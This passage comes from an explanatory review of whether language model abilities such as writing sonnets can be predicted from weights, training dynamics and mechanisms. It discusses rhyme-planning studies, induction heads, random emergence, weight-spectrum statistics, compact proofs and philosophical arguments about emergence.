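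For forecasting, it matters more that the models rhyme in either case. When Ma and Rui changed the rhyme word, Llama 3.1 70B produced the substituted rhyme 75% of the time, so it must rhyme fairly well. Someone who knew how Claude or Gemma 3 27B works, and found no working plan at the line break in Llama, might have predicted that Llama couldn't rhyme. Maar and colleagues traced most of the effect in four couplets to two heads in Gemma 2 9B, but even those heads attend to both the rhyme word and the line break. They are in layers 30 and 31, while the head whose removal most damaged single-word rhymes in Llama 3.1 8B is in the first layer, so rhyming can probably fail at several stages.

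### Seven rhymes in fourteen lines

All five studies concern rhymes between neighbouring lines. In the Shakespearean scheme, ABAB CDCD EFEF GG, only the final couplet rhymes this way. Line 3 has to rhyme with line 1 rather than the nearer line 2. A head that attended to the most recent line ending would produce neighbouring rhymes, such as AABB, instead of ABAB. The model needs a way to select the right line, perhaps by its position in the stanza, and we can't learn how it does so from the couplet experiments.

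The sonnet's rhyme scheme is also easier than it looks, because the model can produce it one rhyme at a time. Lines 1, 2, 5, 6, 9, 10 and 13 can end on any word, and each of the other seven has to rhyme with a line that is already in the text. For example, when the model begins line 12, the last word of line 10 is available to every attention head, just as the first line of a couplet is when the model begins the second. The model doesn't need to choose the rhyme for line 12 when it writes line 1, and no single pass through the layers has to represent all fourteen lines.

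There is little evidence that a single pass encodes much about text far ahead. For comparison with their couplets, Ma and Rui trained linear classifiers to predict upcoming tokens in ordinary text. The classifiers did no better at eight tokens ahead than a guess from word frequencies. They may miss information that the model stores in a more complicated form, but a sonnet is about 150 tokens long, so the model is unlikely to represent its full overall shape at the start.

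The text also carries the consequences of earlier choices, good or bad. Suppose a model rhymes successfully 60% of the time, as Qwen3 14B did with couplets, and that each attempt is independent. Its chance of getting all seven rhymes in a sonnet is

0.6⁷ ≈ 0.028

or about one sonnet in 36. At 95% per rhyme, the chance would be about 70%. Real attempts aren't independent, and line 1 may end on a word that has hardly any rhymes. But the calculation shows why a model that seems competent with couplets can still fail at most sonnets, even if it uses the same mechanism throughout.

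Hanna and Ameisen suggest that training may do little to encourage models to plan around this. When a model learns from a poem, it makes each prediction from the words the poet actually wrote. Even if the model's own choice of words would have made the rhyme impossible, its next prediction still continues the poet's line. Its poor choices affect later predictions only when it generates text itself. Hanna and Ameisen think that training methods in which models learn from their own output might encourage more planning.

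Keeping count works in a similar way. After each line, the text contains one more line break, so the model can recover the number of lines from the page instead of storing it. One head would be enough in principle. If it attends equally to the first token and to every line break, and to nothing else, the first token's weight after n line breaks is

1 / (n + 1)

After 12 line breaks this is 0.077, and after 13 it is 0.071. An MLP could use this difference to tell when the next line is the last. A model could also count stanzas or recognise the final couplet. Language models have met the length requirement fairly easily for some time. In 2024, GPT-4 was already writing poems of suitable lengths for sonnets, villanelles (19 lines) and sestinas (39 lines).

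### Metre

Metre requires a different kind of information. After "And stood for years, enduring", the model has used seven of the line's ten syllables. The remaining three must be stressed, unstressed and stressed. "Every trick" and "sun and rain" fit, but "rain and sunlight" has one syllable too many. To keep to the metre consistently, the model needs to represent how far the line has progressed and how the candidate words sound.

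In this couplet from Gemma 2 9B, steering changed the rhyme and left the metre intact. But in another published example, the unsteered model wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing", which has nine syllables. When Maar and colleagues steered it towards "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light", which has ten. Neither line is a mistake, because nobody asked for a strict metre, but the rhyme experiments evidently can't be used to test metre.

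The features in Qwen3 that respond near the end of a line might be part of a mechanism for metre, depending on what they respond to. If they track syllables, they could help a model keep to pentameter. If they respond to a nearly complete sentence or to the usual number of words in a line, they could trigger the choice of a rhyme without making the line scan. Researchers would need to know which of these the features track before using them to predict whether a model can write in metre.

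The evidence on how models write poetry by default is clearer. In *Cultural Collapse*, Heuser (2025) analysed more than 15,000 model-written poems and found that they used rhyme more traditionally than the poetry of any historical period, even when the models were told not to use traditional forms. Heuser adds that models struggle to avoid "sing-song" verse with regular metre. In *TrochAIc*, Glaser (2025) observes that chatbots often use the word "sing-song" themselves when asked about the value of metre, and argues that GPT models reinforce one narrow strand of metrical history.

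A model can write regular verse out of habit without being able to control the metre. It may produce something close to iambic metre because so many of the poems in its training data use it, and still fail when a prompt specifies a less common pattern or an exact number of syllables. A fair test would have to ask for several metres, including ones the model would not use by default, and check each line.

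### The turn and the sense of the whole

The turn is harder to connect to components because it has no fixed form. A model can imitate one by beginning line 9 with "Yet" or "But", which requires little more than counting lines. In a real turn, the last six lines answer or complicate the first eight, so it depends on what those eight lines are about. The five rhyme studies don't address this. A researcher can test a rhyme by swapping the sound "-ick" for "-ain" and checking the next line in a pronouncing dictionary, but it isn't obvious what to inject or replace to test a turn.

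Hanna and Ameisen's results give some reason not to assume that a model that plans for one requirement will plan for others. Qwen3 14B prepares for "accountant" by writing "an" but rarely prepares a line for its rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that models learn to plan piecemeal, starting with cases that are common in training and matter most for predicting text. "A" and "an" are far more common than couplets, which are more common than poems with a well-made turn.

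Maar and colleagues found a similar separation between tasks. The heads that carried the rhyme contributed little to answering questions, where a different head was important. The models did plan for meaning, at least over short distances, since in all 23 of them, steering towards a different answer also changed whether the model wrote "a" or "an" before it. But identifying a model's rhyming heads would not help much in predicting whether its poem will make sense.

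Rhyme and sense can compete. When the Anthropic researchers injected "green", Claude wrote a sensible line that didn't rhyme. Each line of a good sonnet has to end with one word that satisfies both requirements, even if the model has separate components for each.

### Verse in other languages

A mechanism that works in English may not be enough in other languages, because models have to learn pronunciation from text, and most languages have much less of it. *LLMs Got Rhythm?* (2026) tested eight models on modern Greek. The best, Claude 4.5, identified the type of rhyme correctly 53.8% of the time, and did that well only when it wrote out its reasoning and had reference material to consult. Llama 3.1 70B averaged 16.2%, and the 8-billion-parameter version averaged 8.8%.

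Writing Greek verse was harder still. Without help, the models met the requested rhyme in under 4% of cases. When the researchers added a program that checked the sounds and sent failed poems back for another attempt, the success rate rose to 73.1%, or 19 of the 26 test cases. The models' heads and layers were the same in both conditions. The improvement came from giving the models more attempts and a reliable check of each one, so anyone predicting whether a model can write rhymed Greek has to specify what other software it runs with.

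The same idea could improve the odds in the earlier sonnet example. If a program allowed a model with 60% accuracy up to five independent attempts at each rhyme, the chance of completing all seven rhymes would rise from about 3% to 93%. This would help with the rhymes but not with the metre or the sense.

*Creating a digital poet* (2026) describes a contrasting case in Hebrew, a seven-month workshop in which the organisers taught a model through prompts alone. The model learned to write coherent free verse in the style of contemporary Hebrew poets, but the organisers failed to teach it consistent rhyme and classical metre. They think this is probably because a system that predicts the next word lacks the planning that rhyme requires.

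The experiments on couplets make that explanation doubtful. Most of the open models choose their rhymes without planning them at the line break, and they predict one token at a time in both English and Hebrew. A weaker grasp of Hebrew sounds, or of the conventions of formal Hebrew verse, would explain the failure at least as well. Someone could test this by asking the model to identify Hebrew rhymes instead of writing them.

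### How good the poems are

The largest recent survey suggests that models can use many more rhymes than they usually do. In *Language Models are Lazy Poets*, Matthews and Hamilton (2026) had 16 open models write about 1.1 million English poems in 15 forms on 248 subjects. They collected pairs of rhyming words that ended lines no more than two lines apart. Even the model with the smallest range, Qwen3 4B, rhymed 3,794 different words, and OLMo 3.1 32B rhymed 6,929.

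The models used this vocabulary unevenly. The most common 1% of rhyming pairs made up 31% to 50% of all rhymes, depending on the model. In a collection of 1,442 published poems, the figure was 12%. That collection is far smaller and has a different mix of forms, so the comparison is approximate. The models also repeated words and phrases, not just rhymes. Every model used the word "light" in more than 40% of its poems, and one in six poems from the Ministral family began with "in twilight's hush".

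Larger models rhymed more distinct words (the correlation with size was 0.77), but they did not rhyme a significantly larger share of their vocabulary. Matthews and Hamilton conclude that a repetitive model may still have a wide range of rhymes available. A reader of ten sonnets would probably underestimate that range. Someone who studied the model's internals could just as easily overestimate the variety of rhymes in its sonnets, because a complete catalogue of its rhyme features might list thousands of sounds and words without showing that half the rhymes it writes will come from a tiny fraction of them.

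Repetition may even help a model keep to a sonnet's rhyme scheme, because a common ending such as "light" has dozens of easy rhymes, while a more original one might have almost none. If so, prompts that push a model towards unusual words should make it break the rhyme scheme more often. Matthews and Hamilton's survey can't confirm this because they did not check whether the poems kept to their forms or scanned.

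Judging quality is more difficult. *Phun-Bench* (2026), a test of how well models understand the sounds of Chinese, cites a 2024 finding by Porter and Machery that readers rated GPT-3.5's poems higher than human poems on qualities such as rhythm. That model is now long out of date, but the result already showed that readers can enjoy regular verse that isn't especially ambitious.

Using models as judges would make large tests affordable, but their scores can be unreliable. *Capabilities and Evaluation Biases of Large Language Models in Classical Chinese Poetry* (2025) compared automated scores with expert reviews of poems in the Tang style. Models with similar training data rated quality similarly, but their shared standards were inaccurate. High scores from several models may therefore reflect only those shared standards. Testing a forecast that a model will write a sonnet with a convincing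 turn still requires human readers.

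## Forecasting abilities from weights and training

The rhyme studies all began with models that could already rhyme. To forecast an ability, researchers have to find some sign of it before they test for it, either during training or in the finished weights. So far they have had some success predicting when a particular kind of head will form, which of several related models is better overall, and how accurate a tiny model must be at one mathematical task.

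### Induction heads during training

Developers save copies of a model's weights, called checkpoints, at intervals during training. By comparing checkpoints, researchers can see when a component formed and what else changed at about the same time. Olsson and colleagues did this for induction heads, the heads that continue a sequence from earlier in the text, in 34 transformers. They compared the heads' formation with how much each model gained from a longer context:

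in-context learning = loss at the 50th token − loss at the 500th token

The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct token, averaged here over many texts.

In models with more than one layer, this gain was below 0.15 until about 2.5 billion tokens into training. By 5 billion tokens it was about 0.4, and it stayed there until the end. A gain of 0.4 means the model gives the correct token roughly 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th position as at the 50th. Induction heads formed during the same period, which comes 1% to 2% of the way through training for the large models. One-layer models formed no induction heads and gained little from the extra context.

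The models' predictions changed as one would expect if induction heads were responsible. On the first paragraph of a Harry Potter novel, the models became better at completing "The Dursleys" once the name had appeared. They became worse at predicting "Potter" in "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before. Someone who knew only that induction heads were about to form could have forecast both the improvement and the new mistake.

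To test whether the heads caused the gain, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that each key could include part of the previous token's key:

new kⱼ = s × kⱼ + (1 − s) × kⱼ₋₁

where s is a number between 0 and 1 that each head learns. A head can then find tokens by what came before them without help from an earlier layer. With this change, one-layer models also learned to use their context, and deeper models did so earlier than usual. In small models without MLPs, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all of the gain.

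Olsson and colleagues had only 15 checkpoints for each large model and did not remove any heads from these models. They also point out that something else, such as the models learning to combine layers at all, could have produced both the heads and the gain.

### Predicting when the heads will form

Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found that the timing depends mainly on two settings that developers choose before training. One is the batch size B, the number of texts the model processes before each update of its weights. The other is the context size C, the number of tokens in each text. They trained models with 50 million to 350 million parameters, added existing Pythia models with up to about 7 billion, and fitted

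N = e^13.26 × B^0.63 × C^0.38

where N is the number of training tokens at which induction heads begin to form. With 16 texts of 1,024 tokens per batch, N is about 46 million tokens, or 2,800 updates. The correlation between predicted and observed values was 0.986, and the size of the model made no significant difference. Aoyama and colleagues estimated the constants from runs like these, so the correlation partly measures how well the equation fits known results. But when they repeated six of the configurations with two more random seeds (the starting numbers that determine a model's initial weights and the order of its data), the heads formed at nearly the same time.

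Whether the heads form at all depends on the training text. Aoyama and colleagues generated artificial text in which they controlled how often a token recurred and how reliably the same token followed it the second time. After training 60 models on different combinations, they estimated the boundary as

reliability = 0.156 × frequency^−0.378

The same continuation has to follow about 37% of the time if 10% of tokens are repeats of this kind, and about 89% of the time if only 1% are.

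A developer could make this prediction before training starts, so it is close to a real forecast. But it is about when a component forms, and earlier formation doesn't necessarily mean a better model. When Aoyama and colleagues increased the batch size beyond 64 without adding training data, induction heads formed earlier but the final loss got worse.

### Abilities that appear at random

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied abilities instead of components in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*. They used Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Each size has ten copies that differ only in their random seed, and each copy has 154 checkpoints. In the main copying task, the model had to complete the digits "1 … 9 1 … 8" with "9". The other tasks were repeating the second half of a split word, continuing a numbered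 list, and indirect object identification (choosing "Mary" in the sentence about Mary and John). They counted an ability as present once the model gave the correct token the highest probability.

Larger models acquired the abilities more often and, on average, earlier. All ten copies with 160 million parameters and all ten with 410 million learned the copying task, but some smaller copies never did. Most copies around the size of GPT-2 small failed at indirect object identification, although GPT-2 small does it well.

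The abilities also appeared suddenly. *Why Language Model Capabilities Emerge Randomly* (2026), a blog post about the same experiments, describes one 410-million-parameter run in which the probability of the correct digit stayed near zero for most of training, then jumped to about 0.6 in a very short interval.

To find out what had changed, Baherwani and colleagues transferred the attention patterns of individual heads from the first checkpoint that could do the task to the one before it. The earlier checkpoint kept its own MLPs and values, so the transfer changed only where the heads attended. Transferring the patterns of up to 16 heads recovered most of the improvement, so the earlier checkpoint evidently already had most of what the task required. For the copying task, two heads were enough to recover most of the improvement, one that attended to the previous token and one that attended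 to the token to copy.

A simpler task helps explain why finding the right pattern takes so long. The model is given a row of 16 random bits and has to produce a second row, in which each bit shows whether the number of 1s in a few fixed positions of the first row is odd. It has to learn which positions matter. There are 560 ways to choose three positions out of 16 and 12,870 ways to choose eight. With eight positions, the model made almost no progress in 10,000 training steps. When the researchers raised the attention scores of the correct positions, it learned the task in under 1,000 steps.

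More heads per layer helped, even when each head was smaller. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that each head searches for the pattern separately. If every head had an independent 1% chance of finding it, the chance that at least one succeeds would be

1 − 0.99^H

where H is the number of heads. That is 8% with 8 heads and 72% with 128. Real heads aren't independent, but the calculation shows how a larger model could be more likely to acquire an ability without containing any new type of component.

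These results seem to conflict with those of Aoyama and colleagues, who could predict when induction heads form and found little variation between seeds. Pythia's batches contain 1,024 texts of 2,048 tokens, so their equation predicts that induction heads start forming after about 390 of the 143,000 updates. Consistent with this, even small Pythia models learned early to repeat the second half of a split word. But one 410-million-parameter model took most of its training to learn to copy the longer string, even though that also seems to be a task for induction heads. Perhaps copying simple repetitions helps predict ordinary text so often that every run learns it quickly, while learning longer or rarer patterns depends more on chance. If so, we can't tell which copying tasks a model can do from knowing that it has induction heads.

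### One training run

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, examined the effect of chance with many more copies. In one experiment they trained small transformers from hundreds of seeds to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40 digits. At many sizes the models fell into two groups, one that could do the longer sums and one that mostly couldn't. The average accuracy at a given size is then

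average = p × a + (1 − p) × b

where p is the share of successful runs, a is their accuracy and b is the accuracy of the others. If half the runs succeed with 90% accuracy and the rest score zero, the average is 45%, which describes none of them.

As the models grew, p and a mostly rose gradually. A developer who trained one model at each size could still see a sudden jump at whichever size a run happened to succeed. Some runs succeeded at a much smaller size than the one at which most runs did. For addition, successful runs first appeared with three layers when the researchers varied depth, and with two heads per layer when they varied width.

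Zhao and colleagues found something similar in language models. They replaced the last attention layer and the output layer of Qwen2.5-0.5B with random weights, then trained the model further on news text mixed with multiple-choice questions from MMLU. They did this 80 times for each mixture. With 5% MMLU, most copies scored near zero because they hadn't relearned how to answer in the required format. With 10%, some stayed near zero and others reached at least the 25% expected from guessing. With more than 20%, all 80 scored around 25% or better. Every copy of the larger Qwen2.5-1.5B succeeded with 10% MMLU.

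A forecast for a model trained only once should therefore be a probability. Even ten successes out of ten in Pythia leave the true success rate quite uncertain, since a rate of 74% would produce that result 5% of the time. The training loss is also of little help in predicting abilities. *Why Language Model Capabilities Emerge Randomly* reports that Pythia copies of the same size ended with similar losses but quite different abilities.

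Researchers would find it hard to reduce this uncertainty by watching for the attention pattern. Baherwani and colleagues identified the relevant heads by comparing checkpoints from before and after the ability appeared, so they had to know that it had appeared. The pattern and the ability also arrived between the same two checkpoints, so the pattern would give almost no warning. Different examples of a task can also depend on different heads. In the 410-million-parameter copies, the 16 most important heads for two copying examples overlapped by 23% on average, compared with the 5% expected by chance. Only seven of the ten copies learned every example. Rhyming would be even harder to monitor, because models such as Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.1 70B do it in different ways.

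Borrowed attention patterns may be more useful for showing that a failed test isn't evidence that an ability is far off. The earlier Pythia checkpoints failed the tasks but succeeded, or came close, when given the attention weights of a few heads from a later checkpoint. This method needs another checkpoint that already has the ability, and Baherwani and colleagues tried it only on simple tasks in models with fewer than a billion parameters.

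### The shape of the weight matrices

Someone who downloads a finished model usually has no intermediate checkpoints and may not know what data it was trained on. Martin, Peng and Mahoney (2020), in *Predicting trends in the quality of state-of-the-art neural networks*, asked whether the weights alone reveal how good such a model is. For a weight matrix W with N rows, they calculate

X = WᵀW / N

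and find the eigenvalues of X. These numbers, written λ, show how strongly the matrix stretches vectors in different directions. In a large random matrix, they all lie within a limited range. Training usually produces some much larger ones, which form a long tail. Martin and colleagues fit a power law to that tail:

density at λ ∝ λ^−α

A small α means a heavy tail with many large eigenvalues. If α is 2, a tenth of the eigenvalues in the tail are more than ten times the value where the tail begins, compared with only a thousandth if α is 4. Their theory, which borrows from statistical physics, links values near 2 to layers that have captured patterns at many scales in the data, and values well above 6 to layers that are poorly trained or too large for the data.

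They summarise a whole model with

α̂ = average over layers of (α × log λ_max)

where λ_max is the largest eigenvalue in a layer. Lower values should mean better models. In a series of 19 related image models, α̂ accounted for 89% of the variation in test error. In three other series it accounted for 92% to 98%, although in two of those the largest eigenvalue alone did slightly better.

The results for OpenAI's early language models were less straightforward.

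| Model | α̂ |
|---|---|
| GPT | 7.01 |
| GPT-2 small | 9.62 |
| GPT-2 medium | 9.74 |
| GPT-2 large | 7.67 |
| GPT-2 xl | 7.17 |

From GPT-2 medium to xl, the score improves with size as expected. But the original GPT, which had the poorest training data, gets the best score. Martin and colleagues trace this to layers with unusually small eigenvalues, which lower α̂ without reflecting better training. The plain average of α correctly ranks GPT below GPT-2 small, but it barely separates the three largest models (3.82, 3.97 and 3.81). An analyst therefore has to know roughly how well a model was trained to choose between these statistics, even though both are meant to measure that.

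Martin and colleagues advise caution when comparing very different architectures. Their broader analysis of 108 image models may also make the statistics look more predictive than they are, because it included only architectures in which the statistics correlated with test error in the expected direction.

Even a perfect quality score couldn't identify an ability, because eigenvalues don't show which directions a matrix uses. In the toy head that follows "Monday" with "Tuesday", changing where W_O writes can make the head repeat "Monday" instead without changing the eigenvalue. More generally, rotating what a matrix reads or writes leaves its whole spectrum unchanged, but may cause the model to lose an ability or acquire a different one.

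### Later tests of weight statistics

Thamm, Staats and Rosenow (2022), in *Random matrix analysis of deep neural network weight matrices*, question the power law. They found that most of a trained network's singular values (the square roots of the eigenvalues, apart from scaling) look random, and that only the largest seem to hold learned information. Those large values did not, in general, follow a power law. A fitted α could still be a useful summary, but it wouldn't have the meaning the theory gives it.

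Wilson, Hodgkinson and colleagues (2026), in *Why Heavy-Tailed Weight Spectra Predict Model Quality*, derived a different score from probability theory. It uses only the final layer's weights, and in its simplest form it depends on

½ log (ordinary average of the eigenvalues / geometric average of the eigenvalues)

Lower scores should mean better models. For eigenvalues of 4 and 1, the two averages are 2.5 and 2, so the score is 0.11. The score would be zero if the eigenvalues were equal. In a language model, the final layer is the unembedding matrix, so the score does not directly measure any attention head.

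Wilson and colleagues tested it on six Pythia models and six Qwen3.5 models. Its correlation with accuracy was −0.66 for Pythia on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, and −0.77 for Qwen on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. These correlations are fairly strong, but each comes from only six models, and a random ranking would do at least as well about 9% of the time for Pythia and 5% for Qwen. Model size is also an obvious alternative predictor, because larger models in a family usually do better and their size is known without analysing the weights.

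The score also followed test error closely as two Pythia models trained, with correlations of 0.97 and 0.99. However, Wilson and colleagues set one constant for this analysis using the checkpoint with the lowest test error, so the result was not independent of test data. They found no correlation for vision transformers or for image models that used dropout just before the final layer.

*Data-Free Metrics Don't Work* (2026) reports a worse result for α, α̂ and similar statistics. When layers of image and language models were given new random weights, the statistics had almost no correlation with test accuracy. Martin and colleagues had a somewhat different task, comparing related models as their developers had released them. But a measure of quality should reflect damage, and a user without test data couldn't tell whether a downloaded model was damaged.

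Another weakness, which the paper's subtitle points to, is that weights can change without changing what a model does. For example, doubling a head's W_Q and halving its W_K doesn't affect the head's behaviour, but it multiplies W_Q's largest eigenvalue by four and divides W_K's by four. This changes α̂ unless both matrices have the same α.

### Proving accuracy from a mechanism

An explanation of how a model works can also be used to prove a minimum accuracy for the model. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) does this for small transformers that find the largest number in a short list.

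The simplest proof is to run the model on every possible list. This gives the exact accuracy and requires no understanding of how the model works, but it isn't a forecast. With numbers from 0 to 63, it takes about 16.8 million runs for lists of four and about 281 trillion for lists of eight.

Knowing the mechanism makes a shorter proof possible. Suppose that a model has one head, which gives larger numbers more attention and copies whatever it attends to. Let g be the smallest difference between the attention score of the largest number in a list and that of any smaller one. In a list of four, the weight w on the largest number is then at least

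w ≥ 1 / (1 + 3e^−g)

Now let c be the smallest lead that attending to the largest number gives it over any wrong answer. Let d be the biggest lead that attending to one of the other numbers could give a wrong answer over the right one. The model must be correct if

w × c > (1 − w) × d

If g is 4, w is at least 0.948, and the model is correct as long as d is less than about 18 times c. Leaving aside the effect of position, someone can check this with two tables of 4,096 entries, one for attention scores and one for copying, however long the lists are. Some lists may fail the check, for example when two numbers are close together. These lists count as errors in the proof, so the share that pass is the model's guaranteed minimum accuracy.

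However, the explanation has to cover nearly everything the weights do. Suppose it predicts a gap of 4, but each attention score can differ from its predicted value by up to 1.5 in either direction. A proof has to allow for the worst case, in which the predicted score is 1.5 too high for the largest number and 1.5 too low for its rival. The guaranteed gap is then only 1, w could be as low as 0.475, and d has to be smaller than c. The proof can no longer show that the model is as accurate as before, even though it may be.

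Worst-case errors compound when a proof covers several matrices in a row. Gross and colleagues found that more faithful explanations gave better guarantees, but they identified this buildup of unexplained error as a key challenge. The problem would be far worse in a model with 32 layers. A proof also needs an exact definition of success, and nobody has one for the turn in a sonnet.

The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment, has proposed estimating a model's behaviour from its weights without requiring a proof. Its approach treats unexplained quantities as independent unless there is a reason to think otherwise. Suppose that 100 unexplained terms each add or subtract 0.1. The total could be as large as 10, and a proof has to allow for that, but if the signs are independent, the total will typically be about 1. The same reasoning can be used to estimate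 averages from one step of a network to the next. If a neuron's input follows a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 2, and the neuron replaces negative values with zero, its average output is 2 / √(2π), or about 0.8, which can be calculated without running the neuron on any examples.

Such estimates could be especially useful for rare behaviour. If a model does something once in a billion prompts, a million test prompts will almost certainly miss it. But training makes components depend on one another, as the backup heads and the copy-suppression head do in GPT-2 small. An estimate that treated such heads as independent could be badly wrong, so researchers would still have to find the important connections between them.

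### Comparison with forecasts from behaviour

The main alternative is to predict a model's performance from tests of other models, as Meta did for its largest Llama 3 model. The table compares these forecasts with ones based on weights and training.

| Basis of the forecast | What it needs | What it predicts | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training settings and repetition in the data | Measurements from earlier training runs | When and whether induction heads form | Which tasks they will support |
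| Attention patterns in checkpoints | Frequent checkpoints and a known pattern to look for | That an ability may be close | Abilities that use an unknown pattern |
| Weight statistics | The weights, and related models for comparison | Rough order of quality | Every specific ability |
| Proof from a mechanism | The weights, a nearly complete explanation and an exact definition of the task | A guaranteed minimum accuracy | Any accuracy that depends on unexplained parts |
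| Scaling curves | A series of smaller models and a benchmark | The average score of a larger model | Tasks without a benchmark, and variation between runs |
| Scores of related models | Test results from similar models | A likely range | Where in that range a particular model falls |

Scaling curves can predict a benchmark score well even if individual abilities appear at random, because the score averages over many of them. Baherwani and colleagues cite a hypothesis by Michaud and colleagues that models learn many separate skills abruptly and that their overall performance therefore improves smoothly. Suppose a benchmark tests 1,000 skills and a model has an independent 70% chance of learning each one. Its score will nearly always fall between 67% and 73%. Someone could forecast that score accurately without knowing which skills the model will learn.

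Tests of related models have the same problem. The ten Pythia copies of each size have the same architecture and training data, which makes them about as closely related as models can be, but at the smaller sizes only some could copy the string. Their results give a reasonable estimate of the chance that an eleventh copy would succeed, but a more definite prediction would require examining that copy's weights or testing it.

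Some sudden improvements are easier to predict because they come from how people measure success. If success on each rhyme is independent of the others, a model's chance of getting all seven of a sonnet's rhymes right rises much more sharply than its success rate on individual rhymes.

| Success at each rhyme | All seven rhymes correct |
|---|---|
| 60% | 3% |
| 75% | 13% |
| 85% | 32% |
| 95% | 70% |

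A developer who counted only fully rhymed sonnets might see almost no success in small models and then a rapid rise, but counting single rhymes would show steady progress that the developer could extrapolate. Schaeffer and colleagues have argued that many apparent jumps in ability result from this kind of all-or-nothing measure. Zhao and colleagues found that the two groups of models in their experiments remained distinct even on continuous measures such as loss, so a better measure doesn't remove the element of chance.

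## Whether knowledge of the parts could ever be enough

All the forecasts so far have had to work around unexplained parts of the model. Scientists and philosophers have general reasons for disagreeing about whether a language model would still surprise researchers who had a correct description of its every head, neuron and connection. Most of their arguments come from physics, philosophy and neuroscience, and are older than language models.

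### New concepts for larger systems

The physicist Philip Anderson (1972), in *More Is Different*, accepted that all matter obeys the same basic laws but denied that anyone could start from those laws and reconstruct the universe. An ammonia molecule, for example, is a pyramid of three hydrogen atoms and one nitrogen atom. About 30 billion times a second, the nitrogen slips through to the other side, turning the pyramid inside out. Hydrogen phosphide, a similar molecule twice as heavy, flips at a tenth of that rate, and sugar molecules, with about 40 atoms, never flip. All three obey the same laws, but someone who had studied only ammonia would have little reason to think of a molecule as permanently left-handed or right-handed. Anderson adds that physicists had all the laws they needed to explain superconductivity for 30 years before anyone explained it.

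Language models offer a small example of how knowledge of the parts can be insufficient. Queries, keys and values describe any single head completely, but explaining induction also requires the idea that one head leaves information for another to use. That idea is not in the equations for either head.

However, physicists did eventually explain superconductivity. Anderson's examples show that the laws don't supply the concepts needed to explain such behaviour, but it might still be derivable once someone finds those concepts. Anderson expected building up from the parts to be "all but impossible", but thought that analysing a known whole could be fruitful. Interpretability research has mostly started from known behaviour too. Wang and colleagues, for example, worked backwards from a task that GPT-2 small could already do. Elhage and colleagues did derive unexpected errors from weights alone,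 but only in a one-layer model.

### Wholes that follow only by simulation

*Weak Emergence*, by the philosopher Mark Bedau (1997), gives a more exact account of how a whole can depend on its parts and still be unpredictable. Bedau calls a system's property weakly emergent if it follows from the rules for the parts and the starting conditions, but can be derived only by simulation, which means applying the rules step by step. In strong emergence, the whole has causal powers that do not come from its parts, an idea he finds "uncomfortably like magic". Weak emergence involves no such powers. It also doesn't just reflect ignorance, since on Bedau's definition even a being that could calculate at enormous speed would have to run the simulation.

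One of Bedau's main examples is the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, which takes place on a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. At each step, a dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a living cell survives only if two or three are. Anyone can predict a single cell one step ahead. But a pattern of five cells called the R pentomino grows irregularly, throws off smaller patterns and settles down only after 1,103 steps, in a region of 51 by 109 cells. As far as Bedau knew, the only way to find this out was to run it.

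A transformer seems similar. The equations for one head take a few lines, but working out what a thousand heads do over 150 tokens seems to require running them. If the ability to write sonnets is weakly emergent, no forecast from the parts can be shorter than running the model.

But some outcomes in the Game of Life are easy to derive. A glider is a pattern of five cells that moves one cell diagonally every four steps, so if nothing gets in its way it will be 100 cells further along after 400 steps. A grid of dead cells will never produce a glider. Weak emergence is therefore a property of particular facts about particular patterns, not of the Game of Life as a whole. Some facts about transformers can also be derived easily, from the architecture alone. No head in a model like Llama can attend to later tokens, and a single layer of limited size can't do induction on texts of every length.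 Nobody has proved that the ability to write sonnets has no short derivation.

The idea of weak emergence is also controversial. According to *Strengthening Weak Emergence*, the philosopher Jessica Wilson objects that the idea can describe only the limits of our knowledge. If she is right, someone may yet find a shorter way to predict what we can now predict only by simulation.

### Predicting averages

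An average is often easier to predict than a single case. Bedau points out that one can watch many random starting patterns in the Game of Life, count how often a glider soon appears, and state that frequency as a law. One can measure a language model in the same way, by asking it for a hundred sonnets and counting the good ones.

Deriving such a number from the rule for one cell is harder. Suppose that a fraction p of the cells are alive and that they are scattered independently. After one step, the expected fraction is

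p′ = 28p³(1 − p)⁵(3 − p)

If half the cells are alive at the start, the formula correctly predicts that 27% will be alive after one step. When it is applied repeatedly, the predicted fraction settles at about 37%, but in actual runs on large grids the fraction eventually falls to about 3%. The formula fails because the living cells soon form clusters, so neighbouring cells are no longer independent.

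*Strong Emergence Arising from Weak Emergence* (2022) reports that simple models of the whole grid predicted its behaviour well once the researchers had fitted them to simulation data, while a model that started from the individual cells failed. Meta's scaling curves for Llama 3 resemble the models of the whole grid because they relate one overall measurement to another. Estimates that treat a language model's components as independent could fail for the same reason as the formula for p′.

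### Finite, but too large to check

Patterns in the Game of Life can act as logic gates, and these gates can be arranged to carry out any computation. As Bedau explains, this means no algorithm can determine, for every starting pattern, whether it will ever settle down. This follows because no algorithm can solve the halting problem, which is to determine whether any given program will eventually stop.

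The undecidability proof does not apply to a language model, because it depends on unlimited space and time. A model reads a limited number of tokens from a finite vocabulary and passes them through a fixed number of layers, using numbers with a fixed number of bits, so every pass is certain to end. Llama 3.1 8B performs roughly two arithmetic operations per weight for each new token, or about 16 billion. A 150-token sonnet therefore takes about 2.4 trillion operations, which a modern graphics chip can do in a few seconds.

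Removing the limit on output length doesn't make the question undecidable either. Suppose the model reads only the last C tokens and always chooses the most probable next one. With a vocabulary of V tokens, there are at most V^C different full contexts. The model must eventually stop or return to an earlier context, after which it repeats itself. The argument fails if the model can use unlimited external storage, but writing a sonnet doesn't require any.

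The obstacle is the amount of computation required. A procedure that checked every possible text of a sonnet's length would eventually finish, but it would take too long to run in practice. Shortcuts can reduce the computation, as the compact proofs for small transformers do, but they could not solve an undecidable problem.

### A processor with every part known

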